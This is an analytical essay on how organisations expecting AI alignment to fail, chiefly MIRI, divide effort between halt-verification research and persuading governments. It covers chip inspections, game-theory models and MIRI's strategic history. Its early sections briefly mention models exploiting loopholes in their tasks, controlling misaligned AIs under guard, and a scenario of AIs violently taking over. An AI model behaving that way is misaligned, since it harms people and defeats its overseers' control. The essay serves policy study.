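# How organisations that expect AI alignment to fail divide their effort between verification research and public persuasion

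## What would a halt to AI development need?

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work. AI alignment research tries to make such systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some people in and around that field think it very unlikely that anyone will learn to make smarter-than-human AI safe before somebody builds it. A few organisations run by these alignment pessimists want governments to stop the work.

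Organisations that expect alignment to fail are asking for a halt agreement, an international commitment to stop development towards superintelligence until it can go ahead safely. Governments have to want such an agreement (political will) and be able to check that their rivals are complying (verification). The organisations are small and can't push equally hard on both. How each one divides its money, staff and leaders' time (its allocation) is therefore a bet on the binding constraint, the missing condition that would most raise the chance of a halt if it were met.

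### Why a halt, and why everywhere

The pessimists' case starts from how developers make AI. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, and engineers can neither read a model's goals from those weights nor set those goals by hand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that developers have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from getting models to break their makers' rules and stopping models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks. If a superintelligent system failed in a similar way, people might be unable to correct it.

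Some AI companies hope to have early human-level AIs do the alignment research for them. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if the companies were far more cautious than they are now. They wouldn't rely on it, because the early AIs would have to be aligned already, or else do useful work under guard while misaligned. They also say that they don't fully defend the claim that alignment is off track. Their policy argument needs only a smaller risk, because even a 10% chance of extinction, roughly the figure they attribute to many experts, is far above what governments tolerate in the nuclear industry. Someone fairly hopeful about alignment could accept that argument. But a person who puts the risk at 10% also has to weigh what the world loses by waiting, which matters much less to someone who puts the risk at 90%.

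A halt would leave most current AI in place. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But the halt would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A US–Chinese deal that nobody enforced elsewhere would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) see some use in a US pause, as a costly signal of seriousness and a window for negotiation, but they don't expect it to hold for long.

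In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. That is probably too strong. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, say a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially compared with the present race.

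### Verification

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets a high standard for verification, which must catch even a state prepared to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on fooling the inspectors. To catch such a state, the other parties need to know where the chips are, what they are computing, and what research is going on.

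A halt would first need to track chips, because they are the main physical part of AI, frontier systems need thousands of them, and only a few factories make them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could start with present technology if governments let inspectors in. Voluntary declarations would not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

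Inspectors who find a chip still need to establish what it is being used for. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so an owner can train a model while claiming only to run one. Inspectors might audit logs of a data centre's work, re-run a sample of it on machines both sides trust, or limit how fast clusters of chips can exchange data, since large training runs depend on that exchange. A determined cheat would spread a forbidden run across many small sites.

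Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a developer breaking the halt could match today's result with roughly one eighty-first of the computing, and a limit on chips would be much less effective. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods. To enforce this, inspectors would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, helped by the fact that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. This looks like the weakest of the checks, because ideas don't take up floor space or use power that inspectors could measure.

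How hard a halt would be to verify depends partly on how far a superintelligence project stands out from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it would stand out clearly and be separate from the civilian economy, the conditions under which arms-control checks have worked before. Barnett and Scher of MIRI are less sure, because the infrastructure for dangerous AI has many other uses and inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous uses from ordinary ones. Scher repeats the worry in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. Barnett and Scher's view seems stronger, since the companies now pursuing superintelligence also sell general-purpose models and use the same kinds of chips for both.

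### Political will

Scher and Thiergart describe political will as committed support from key decision-makers, on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. For a halt, it means that governments, above all the United States and China, are ready to adopt and enforce the agreement despite its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. The definition includes enforcement because inspections can only expose hidden breaches, and a state that breaks the agreement openly will stop only if others are willing to impose sanctions or take stronger measures.

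Governments will be willing to halt AI development only if they believe it is dangerous, have an incentive to act on that belief, and trust that other governments will act too.

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Miotti points to some signs of concern since then: a bill to prohibit superintelligence that Alex Sobel MP introduced in the British parliament on 8 September 2026, legislation that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced in the US, and Vice President Vance's advice to AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". None of this shows that the government of the US or China, the two countries that matter most, has accepted what it would lose by stopping.

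A leader can also believe in the danger and do nothing. Scher and Thiergart note that the gains from AI go to whoever develops it while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone, which gives each country a reason to press on if it thinks the risk fairly low. Voters could push leaders the other way. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But respondents give up nothing by saying so, and the poll doesn't measure how many of them would forgive a politician for an economic slump. Scher and colleagues more or less treat incentives as part of belief, since they expect leaders who understood the risk to act.

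Trust is harder to establish, because each side's government has to guess what the other is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that, so far, only Washington seems to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. American opponents of a halt point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than 53 billion dollars of investment. A company's plan isn't government policy, but a nervous rival may treat it as if it were.

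Verification and political will can each partly make up for a lack of the other. Good inspections reduce how much a government has to take on trust. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, and willing governments can grant that access. An organisation that builds better checks can therefore fairly say it is reducing the political will a halt requires, while one that persuades governments can say it is lowering the standard the checks have to meet.

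### Two states that would each stop if the other did

Suppose two rival states are racing, but both would rather stop together than race. Each scores the possible outcomes as below. The numbers are invented, and mainly their order matters.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State stops** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both sides to stop. A side that races alone may win a prize but also risks disaster. If both race, the risk is greater and neither is sure of the prize. A side that stops alone loses to a rival who may wreck the world anyway. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. A Fortune (2026) opinion piece applies it to the US and China. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the defining feature of a stag hunt is that each side prefers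 to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects.

Let p be the probability a state assigns to its rival actually stopping. Stopping is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Stopping is better only when 4p > p + 2, which means p must be above two thirds. If two governments sincerely want a halt but each is only 60% sure that the other will stop, both will keep racing because neither can verify what the other is doing.

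If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the honest state to resume racing without having lost ground, cheating on an honest rival is worth 3 − d, and stopping while the rival cheats is worth 2d instead of 0. The confidence a state needs that its rival will stop then falls to (2 − 2d)/(3 − d). That is 40% if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and about 10% if they catch nine in ten.

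The halt can fail just as easily because a government doesn't want it. Suppose one government doesn't believe the danger is real, and scores a joint race at 5 and racing alone at 6. It will race whatever its rival does, and even perfect inspections won't change that, because it has no reason to sign an agreement.

The prisoner's dilemma lies between these cases. A state prefers a joint halt (4) to a joint race (2) but most prefers to race alone (5), so it cheats if no one checks. If inspectors catch cheating with probability d, and the other state then races too, cheating is worth 5 − 3d on average. Complying is therefore better once d exceeds one third. Verification can sustain a halt here even though neither state would comply without it. It fails only where a government prefers a joint race to a joint halt.

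Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is more like a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue for the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the racers' own premises that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. But they argue that a weapon that strong would invite a rival's pre-emptive attack, might escape its makers' control, and would give its controllers dangerous power at home. Their argument depends heavily on states already believing in these dangers, and campaigners are still trying to create that belief. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

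Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or pause, where racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of researchers. A state's choice depends mostly on how bad it thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If both states think it would be extremely bad, both pause on their own. If they think it would be less bad, a pause holds only if they trust each other, and if they think it would be less bad still, they race even while expecting ruin. This last range is widest when the two states are about equally advanced, which is worrying if China really is only six months behind.

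Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising and the room for a pause is growing. Their evidence is largely open letters and opinion polls, which reflect the views of experts and the public more than those of the people who would sign an agreement. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters and polls.

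### The off switch

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its strategy paper recommends starting with an "off switch" if a halt is not yet politically feasible, because the infrastructure could take years to build. MIRI uses the term to mean the legal, technical and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development if governments later decide to. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building the switch would not mean shutting down all AI development, and that the will for an agreement to stop was certainly not there yet (transcript on openparliament.ca). Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot.

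The ability to halt AI development would require governments to let foreigners count their AI chips, and a government that prefers to race has strong reason to refuse. Barnett and Scher say it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to have this ability, which may be so in principle, but they also call buy-in from key decision-makers the most difficult hurdle to building it.

### The organisations

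The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000, spent most of its history on alignment research and now works on communications and policy. Its Technical Governance Team studies how governments could restrict AI and check compliance. ControlAI, a non-profit run by Andrea Miotti, lobbies legislators and campaigns among the public for a ban on superintelligence. Volunteers for PauseAI, a grassroots movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, protest and lobby for a treaty to pause AI development. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, tries to bring the risk of human extinction into public debate and has also proposed treaty terms.

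Amodo, a British engineering firm, develops hardware for checking what AI chips are doing. Lucid Computing, a start-up, works on ways to prove where AI chips are. Neither company needs to share the pessimists' view of alignment to build these tools. A government might have reasons unrelated to extinction for tracking its exported chips, and Barnett and Scher observe that work on stopping the spread of AI technology would help a country racing to superintelligence as well as one trying to arrange a halt.

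## What can a budget tell us about which constraint an organisation thinks binds?

We can infer from an organisation's budget which constraint it thinks binds only under particular assumptions about how spending helps bring about a halt in AI development. Under those assumptions, a group that spends most of its money on campaigning presumably thinks the constraint is political will, and one that spends most on research presumably thinks it is verification.

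The idea of a binding constraint comes from economists who advise developing countries on which reforms to make first. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argued that a government with limited political capital should start with the reform that would do most for growth, which may not be the one that removes the largest distortion. A country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily might gain almost nothing by dropping the tax if its firms don't want to invest. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) adds that nobody can judge one factor in isolation. Of the countries it compares, Thailand expanded schooling least, yet its income per head boomed, while Ghana's stagnated despite many more years of schooling. A shortage of schooling holds growth back only where schooling is scarcer than the other things growth needs.

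### A point of will and a point of verification

The same reasoning fits a halt agreement. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let W be the chance that the major powers want a halt in time. Let V be the chance that, if they want one, they can verify it well enough for it to hold. The chance of a lasting halt is then

P = W × V.

Suppose W is 0.05 and V is 0.6, so that P is 3%. Raising W by one percentage point lifts P to 3.6%, while raising V by one point lifts it only to 3.05%. The gain from W is 12 times as large because the gain from raising either factor is proportional to the other. Adding a point to the lower factor therefore always raises P more, so by this measure political will is the binding constraint.

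However, a point of V and a point of W may cost different amounts. If a million dollars of campaigning adds a tenth of a point to W, a million dollars of research has to add more than 1.2 points to V to be the better buy. It might, because a few good researchers could work out a new way of inspecting data centres, while a million dollars of advertising is tiny beside everything else that shapes opinion in Washington and Beijing. A group could agree that will is by far the scarcer condition and still spend everything on verification, because it thinks money can hardly move governments.

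The product also treats a failed halt as no worse than no halt. That may be wrong, since an agreement nobody can check might push development into secret state projects. If a halt that governments adopt but cannot verify does half as much harm as a lasting halt does good, a point of W is worth only about five times as much as a point of V. If the harm is more than one and a half times the good, extra political will makes matters worse until verification improves. Hausmann and colleagues warn of a similar risk in economic reform, where removing one distortion while another remains can leave a country poorer.

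### Diminishing returns

A fixed price per percentage point is unrealistic, because the first million dollars spent on almost anything achieves more than the tenth. Let S be the persuasion budget and R the verification research budget, and suppose W is proportional to S^a and V to R^b, with a and b both between 0 and 1. If a is 0.3, doubling the persuasion budget raises W by about 23%, from 5% to a little over 6%. If b is 0.1, doubling the research budget raises V by about 7%, from 60% to about 64%.

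Economists call a and b output elasticities. Each is the percentage gain in the result from a 1% increase in its input. *When causes multiply*, an essay on choosing between charitable causes, uses them to guide how to divide money between causes whose effects multiply rather than add. The essay describes multiplication as an improvement on addition, but still far from a perfect description.

With these curves P is proportional to S^a × R^b. One more dollar of persuasion raises P by a fraction a/S, and one more dollar of research raises it by b/R. The best split makes the two equal, since otherwise the group could gain by moving a dollar across. Persuasion's share of the budget should therefore be

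a / (a + b),

or 75% with the numbers above. W and V have dropped out of the formula. If W were ten times smaller, the best share would still be 75%.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a point of W is worth 12 points of V. Suppose the budget is $10 million, with $7.5 million for persuasion and $2.5 million for research. Another $100,000 would buy about 0.02 points of W or 0.24 points of V, a ratio of 12. With this kind of curve, a dollar buys fewer points of W when W is lower, and this cancels the extra value of each point. So an outsider who sees 75% of the budget go to persuasion can infer that the group thinks spending raises W, in proportional terms, about three times as readily as it raises V, but can't infer which of the two the group thinks is scarcer.

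The cancellation depends on the shape of the curve. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in work for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued that the expected benefits of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow roughly with the logarithm of the money spent, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. He extended the idea to areas with many dissimilar problems, such as a research field or lobbying for related policies. If each doubling of either budget adds the same number of percentage points, scarcity affects the best split again. At W = 0.05 and V = 0.6, the best split is 12 to 1, or about 92% for persuasion. Two organisations could agree on how scarce will is and still choose different splits because they make different assumptions about the shape of the returns, and their accounts would not show those assumptions.

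### When the scarcer condition sets the limit

In the product, V is a chance that applies only if governments want a halt. Someone might picture the two conditions differently. Imagine a hundred possible futures, with governments wanting a halt in 5 of them and workable verification existing in 60. If the 5 all lie within the 60, the chance of a lasting halt is

P = min(W, V),

which is 5%. This might happen if the same crisis that frightened governments also made them fund inspections and let inspectors in. Better verification would then only add futures in which nobody wants a halt. Every dollar should go to persuasion until W catches up with V, and after that the group should raise them together, as someone buys shoes in pairs. For a group that thinks this way, a lopsided budget really does show which condition it believes to be scarcer.

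The opposite complication arises if better verification makes governments more willing, as some groups argue. If each extra point of V in the product also adds a tenth of a point to W, a point of V is worth 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.11, and the advantage of a point of W falls from 12 times to about five and a half. An equal effect in the other direction would raise the value of a point of W only from 0.6 to 0.605. The scarcer political will is, the more the case for verification research depends on its effect on will. A group that spends nearly everything on verification may therefore be trying to ease a shortage of will.

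### What else shapes a split

Organisations with the same beliefs can have opposite budgets, depending on what others already spend. Suppose a group with $10 million thinks that 75% of all the money in the field should go to persuasion. If others already spend $60 million on persuasion and $30 million on verification, the group should put everything into persuasion. If others spend $85 million and $5 million, it should put everything into verification. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a rapid review by Michael Dickens that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned, looked at 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations and concluded that communication and advocacy for putting policies into practice were neglected. An organisation that accepts this conclusion might move into campaigning only because too few others are doing it.

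A budget also reflects the staff an organisation already has. Engineers who build secure chips, like those at Amodo, would probably be of little use in a petition drive, and a good campaigner can't design a chip audit. Most staff were hired because of earlier decisions, so the split partly reflects what the organisation used to believe. Staff also don't always do the work their job titles suggest. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that its chief executive, its president and the researchers on its Technical Governance Team had done most of its work with policymakers and national security professionals. Its accounts list most governance work as research, so some of the money listed as research pays for persuasion.

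Research may also take longer than a political opening lasts. If an accident frightened governments so badly that W jumped from 5% to 50% within weeks, a point of V would become ten times as valuable, but nobody could do years of research in time to use it. A group that expects such a shock should fund verification early, even if it thinks will is the scarce condition today. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a philanthropist who spends on both safety research and influence over AI development to raise the chance that humanity builds safe AI. Earlier estimates had recommended spending just over 1% of the money each year, and the paper calculates that such a schedule might do as much as 40% worse than the best one. A group that wants a halt, rather than safe AI, might get a different answer. But both kinds of group have to decide when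 to spend, and one year's accounts can't separate that decision from the choice of what to spend on.

American law limits how much a charity may spend on lobbying. According to *Measuring lobbying activity*, guidance from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, a charity can choose a test that sets its allowance by its size. Under this test, a charity that spends $8 million a year on its charitable purposes may spend $550,000 of it on lobbying, and the allowance never exceeds $1 million. Only a quarter of the allowance can go to urging the public to contact legislators. The IRS taxes any excess at 25%, and a charity that lobbies too much over four years may lose its tax exemption. If a charity doesn't choose this test, the IRS applies a vaguer one that also considers how much time its staff and volunteers give to lobbying.

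Much of what a campaign for a halt does falls outside the US limits on lobbying by charities. Under the IRS's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (2013), a message counts as lobbying only if it takes a view on specific legislation, and a message to the general public must normally also encourage people to act on it. Discussing a broad problem doesn't count, even if Congress is considering bills about it. A treaty counts as legislation only once the President's representative starts negotiating it with the other prospective parties. So a US charity can spend millions on a book or interviews about extinction, and can promote a treaty that no government is negotiating, without using any of its lobbying allowance. It has to be careful when it asks voters to support a particular bill. The limits may explain why a US charity stays away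 from a bill, but they don't explain well why it would spend little on persuasion in general.

Donors who attach conditions can also decide the split. In a comment on its fundraiser, MIRI said it seeks money mainly from people who will let it try several unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying every one. Its allocation therefore probably reflects its own judgement more than the allocation of a group funded by grants for particular projects would. Even donors who attach no conditions may have given because they liked a past book or paper, and a group that wants them to give again has a reason to produce another.

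Campaigns also tend to cost more than papers, because they need adverts, events and printing on top of wages, while a small research team needs little beyond salaries. MIRI's projections for 2026 put staff costs at about the same level for outreach and research, but other programme costs six times as high for outreach. An organisation that thinks a halt needs equal progress on persuasion and research might therefore spend far more on persuasion because progress there costs more.

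### Better evidence of belief

Economists have tried to infer what non-profits want from how they spend. Steinberg (1986), in *The Revealed Objective Functions of Nonprofit Firms*, estimated how much an extra dollar of fundraising brought in. A charity that wants to provide as much service as possible should stop fundraising when an extra dollar spent raises only a dollar, while one that wants the largest possible budget should continue until it raises nothing. He found that welfare, education and arts organisations behaved like the first type and health organisations like the second. He couldn't tell which of the aims he considered fitted research organisations. He could measure the return on spending because donations come in dollars, but nobody observing MIRI or ControlAI can count the points of W that an interview adds.

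Manski (2004) argued in *Measuring Expectations* that the same choice can fit many combinations of what people want and what they expect, so researchers who see only choices have to assume one to infer the other. He concluded that the study of decisions under partial information "cannot prosper on choice data alone" and recommended asking people for their probabilities. It would be useful to ask a group that wants a halt how likely it thinks the major powers are to want one, how likely they would be to verify it, and how much another million dollars would change each probability.

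Where a group hasn't given numbers, its stated reasons are the next best evidence. MIRI said in its 2025 appeal that its governance researchers would work out which steps governments could take at different levels of political will, and turn them into packages ready to hand to politicians. This suggests that part of the research is meant to help already concerned politicians act, and so partly addresses political will, though the research budget alone might give the impression that MIRI was worried mainly about verification. But the appeal was also meant to attract donors, and a stated reason is stronger evidence when the organisation has something to lose by giving it.

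New money is more informative than the existing budget, because a group can direct it without first dismissing anyone. It can also help an outsider tell which model the group has in mind. A group that believes the scarcer condition sets the limit should put all its new money there until the two are level. A group that believes in the power curves, with their fixed best share, should expand both sides in proportion. Hiring on both sides, as MIRI planned to do at the end of 2024, is hard to reconcile with the first view, unless the group thinks the two conditions are about equally scarce or is filling gaps that others have left.

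MIRI has since had a chance to show its preferences. During its 2025 fundraiser it didn't know whether it could afford one or two more communications staff or many more. Two donors then gave it a total of $12.9 million. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI promised to hire more confidently but didn't say how it would divide the money between communications and governance. The projects it has publicised since then include AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and a giveaway of 1,000 copies of the e-book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are persuasion, but they are weak evidence of the overall split, because campaigns are public from the start and a researcher may work for a year before publishing anything. MIRI's next few hires will be better evidence.

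Work that a group gives up when it could have continued can be even stronger evidence. MIRI gave up enough by moving away from alignment research that the move is good evidence it had lost faith in that work. The move doesn't show whether MIRI thinks political will or verification is scarcer, because MIRI went on to build teams for both. Better evidence on that question would be a group turning down a grant for verification research that it had the staff to do and nobody else was doing. Lack of money, lack of staff and duplication couldn't explain that refusal, so the most likely explanation would be that the group expected the research to achieve too little to be worth its leaders' time.

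## Why did MIRI put communications and policy ahead of alignment research?

MIRI changed course several times before it turned to politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He came to think this was wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had taken up alignment. Later it built communities interested in clear reasoning and the risk of human extinction, worked on the theory of alignment, and in 2017 began a more engineering-heavy programme of alignment research. By the end of 2020 its leaders no longer believed in that programme, and about two years later they decided that persuading governments was more promising.

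### The research push that failed

MIRI kept most of the 2017 programme private. Nate Soares, then its executive director, later described the part he was most excited about as an attempt to find new foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on the training methods behind modern machine learning. In December 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed.

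The pace of alignment research was part of the reason. Soares thought researchers had to succeed before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas. If research was going slowly enough, he thought it better to drop it for something that might be ready in time.

At that point MIRI was considering only alignment research, not policy or public outreach. It considered housing several different approaches, committing to a new one after a period of exploration, or carrying parts of the 2017 work into something else. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the old projects, while MIRI wrote in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was looking for "new angles of attack". Its leaders thought their own approach had failed and were just as pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals from elsewhere, but they kept looking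 for a technical answer.

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI searched for better plans, continued some of its research on a smaller scale, and wrote up its view of the situation. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that things looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI later explained that, until recently, it had placed much more hope in alignment than in a worldwide agreement, because an agreement would so obviously be difficult to enact and enforce.

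An employee giving a personal opinion in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser called its "research push of 2020/2021" absolutely the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. It is reasonable to judge a gamble separately from its result, but that is also a reason not to read too much into the failure. One small group's project had not worked, and its leader couldn't say why.

### What changed in 2023

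MIRI changed its strategy during 2023 and announced the change in January 2024 in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive since October 2023, explained that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers were more receptive than it had expected.

Bourgon pointed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, to explain why MIRI had lost hope in technical work. The models were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, and suggested that developers might reach dangerous AI with few or no further advances in method. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one estimate of 52. MIRI saw little progress on alignment, including in its own work, relative to that timeline, and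 thought that most researchers were working on side issues or assuming the hard parts away.

Nine years is hopelessly short only for someone who already thinks alignment is very hard. One reader of the update thought people might solve it within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By this reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions. Science sometimes advances suddenly when someone drops a wrong assumption, as physics did when Einstein gave up absolute rest, so the reader wanted more money to go to people with unusual ideas. Bourgon's evidence doesn't really address this, because better language models are evidence that the deadline is closer, not that the problem is harder.

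The first evidence that the public was receptive came from Yudkowsky's interview on the Bankless podcast in February 2023 and his article in *TIME* magazine in March. In the article, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. It was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, says it also led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky was surprised by how sensible many non-specialists' first reactions were.

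Prominent scientists also spoke out that year, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. Hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. In December Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum on AI risk. Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking each for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI causing a catastrophe.

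All of this shows that people were paying attention, but it shows much less about what anyone would give up. The company heads who signed the statement went on building more powerful models. The senators had called the forum to discuss "doomsday scenarios", so a question about doomsday is some evidence of Schumer's interest but not much evidence of the Senate's mood. But MIRI was claiming only that the subject had become discussable much faster than it had predicted, and the evidence for that is good. Bourgon wrote that the situation now looked "a little less bleak". He thought policy work was very unlikely to save the world, but more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of.

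The public's response probably did more than pessimism about alignment to decide where MIRI went. In 2020 its leaders had lost faith in their own alignment research and in most of everyone else's, but they still looked for more alignment research to do. They moved to communications and policy only after outsiders began to listen. They had also become more pessimistic about alignment by then, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two reasons.

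### Three objectives and a fallback

The update set three objectives. The policy objective was to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems drastically better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. The communications objective was to explain MIRI's views to a broad audience. The research objective was to continue some alignment work and add studies to support policy and communications. Bourgon expected policy and communications to rank above research, and described communications as a means to the policy goal.

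Two footnotes help to explain why research came last. Soares worried that regulators would struggle to tell when it was safe to resume after a halt. He suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead work on enhancing human intelligence or emulating a human brain in a computer. He and Yudkowsky believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability and should leave the problem to smarter successors. That view gives little reason to fund alignment research today, even if a halt were certain to provide the time for it. When readers asked why MIRI didn't then fund work on enhancing human intelligence, the reply was that encouraging others to do so seemed more sensible than taking it up directly.

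MIRI's fallback was already the off switch if governments lacked the will for a moratorium. Bourgon argued that early laws and precedents would be useful if a serious but survivable AI disaster later alarmed politicians. In May 2024 MIRI asked AI companies as well as governments for the off switch, and specified that it should include international controls on computing power.

The idea of an off switch was not especially radical by then. A commenter just back from a meeting of the United Nations' advisory body on AI told MIRI that the body's interim report mentioned off switches, though most of the report assumed that AI wouldn't be a big deal any time soon. Another reader thought an off switch would address only part of the danger, because a government can close a company's data centre but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded and run on their own machines. This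 reader expected criminals and hobbyists using such models to cause the first serious harm.

MIRI soon dropped the alignment part of its research objective. In January it said it was continuing its alignment programmes, and a reader who asked after the May announcement whether it still did technical alignment research was told "Yes". At the end of June the Agent Foundations team, which worked on the basic theory of how goal-directed systems reason, parted ways with MIRI to continue as independent researchers. A member of the team, abramdemski (2024), wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to the decision. The employee who defended the 2020–21 push thought the team had been a clear success and that its ideas had become basic to how the field discusses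 agency. By the end of the year MIRI (2024) was describing its focus as public communication and policy, in place of technical alignment research.

### Speaking bluntly on purpose

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published its communications strategy, which aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She thought politicians would weaken most AI legislation through compromise until it was useless. In her view, they would adopt and enforce adequate laws "if and only if" they understood that misaligned AI smarter than people would kill everyone, including their own children.

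Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff. She thought addressing them alone would be expensive and probably not enough, since some lack the background to judge MIRI's claims. MIRI therefore also wanted to reach their advisers, especially careful thinkers with national security experience. It didn't expect to convince most recognised AI experts, or think it had to. It wanted to reach the general public because elected politicians try to please voters. It also wanted to keep talking to highly technical people, who are its strongest advocates and best able to hold it to a high standard.

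Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic by staying inside the Overton window, the range of policies considered respectable in public debate, and saving up credibility by not seeming strange. She rejected this advice for three reasons. Plenty of organisations already took that approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so there was a gap for someone to speak candidly. Audiences had grown numb to political language and could recognise manipulation. And MIRI was asking for something so large that, in her view, only the full message could motivate it. She accepted that some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while.

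A reader pointed out that the experts who recommend caution do so knowing that audiences discount political speech. MIRI replied that caution suits particular situations and that AI risk is unusual, because the stakes are extreme, several countries need to act very fast, and the political parties haven't yet taken sides. The reader thought the last point was a reason for caution, since a careless campaign could still make the issue partisan. The reader's argument seems stronger to me only if bluntness does polarise people, and neither side offered evidence on that.

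Another reader thought polarisation would be especially harmful to a campaign like MIRI's. A halt has to cover every major power, so the campaign might do more harm than good if blunt messages hardened opinion in even one of them and its government refused to cooperate. This reader advised MIRI to focus more on raising the lowest level of concern in the population than on raising the average.

Candour also commits MIRI to defending its claims as stated, and readers challenged the claim that everyone will die. One, who works full time on reducing AI risk, put the chance of human extinction at about 20% even if misaligned AI took complete control, and the chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something as bad at 50%. The reader argued that an AI might care about humans very slightly and that keeping some alive would take almost none of its resources, and suggested the milder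 phrase "AIs might violently take over the world". Duleba thought this sounded like a film in which plucky humans win, and didn't want to use "weirdness points" on exotic scenarios in which a few people survive. A critic replied that she had rejected the advice to save weirdness points. A second MIRI respondent gave a better defence, saying that he thought survival of that kind was far less than 10% likely and that he would not use such confident language otherwise.

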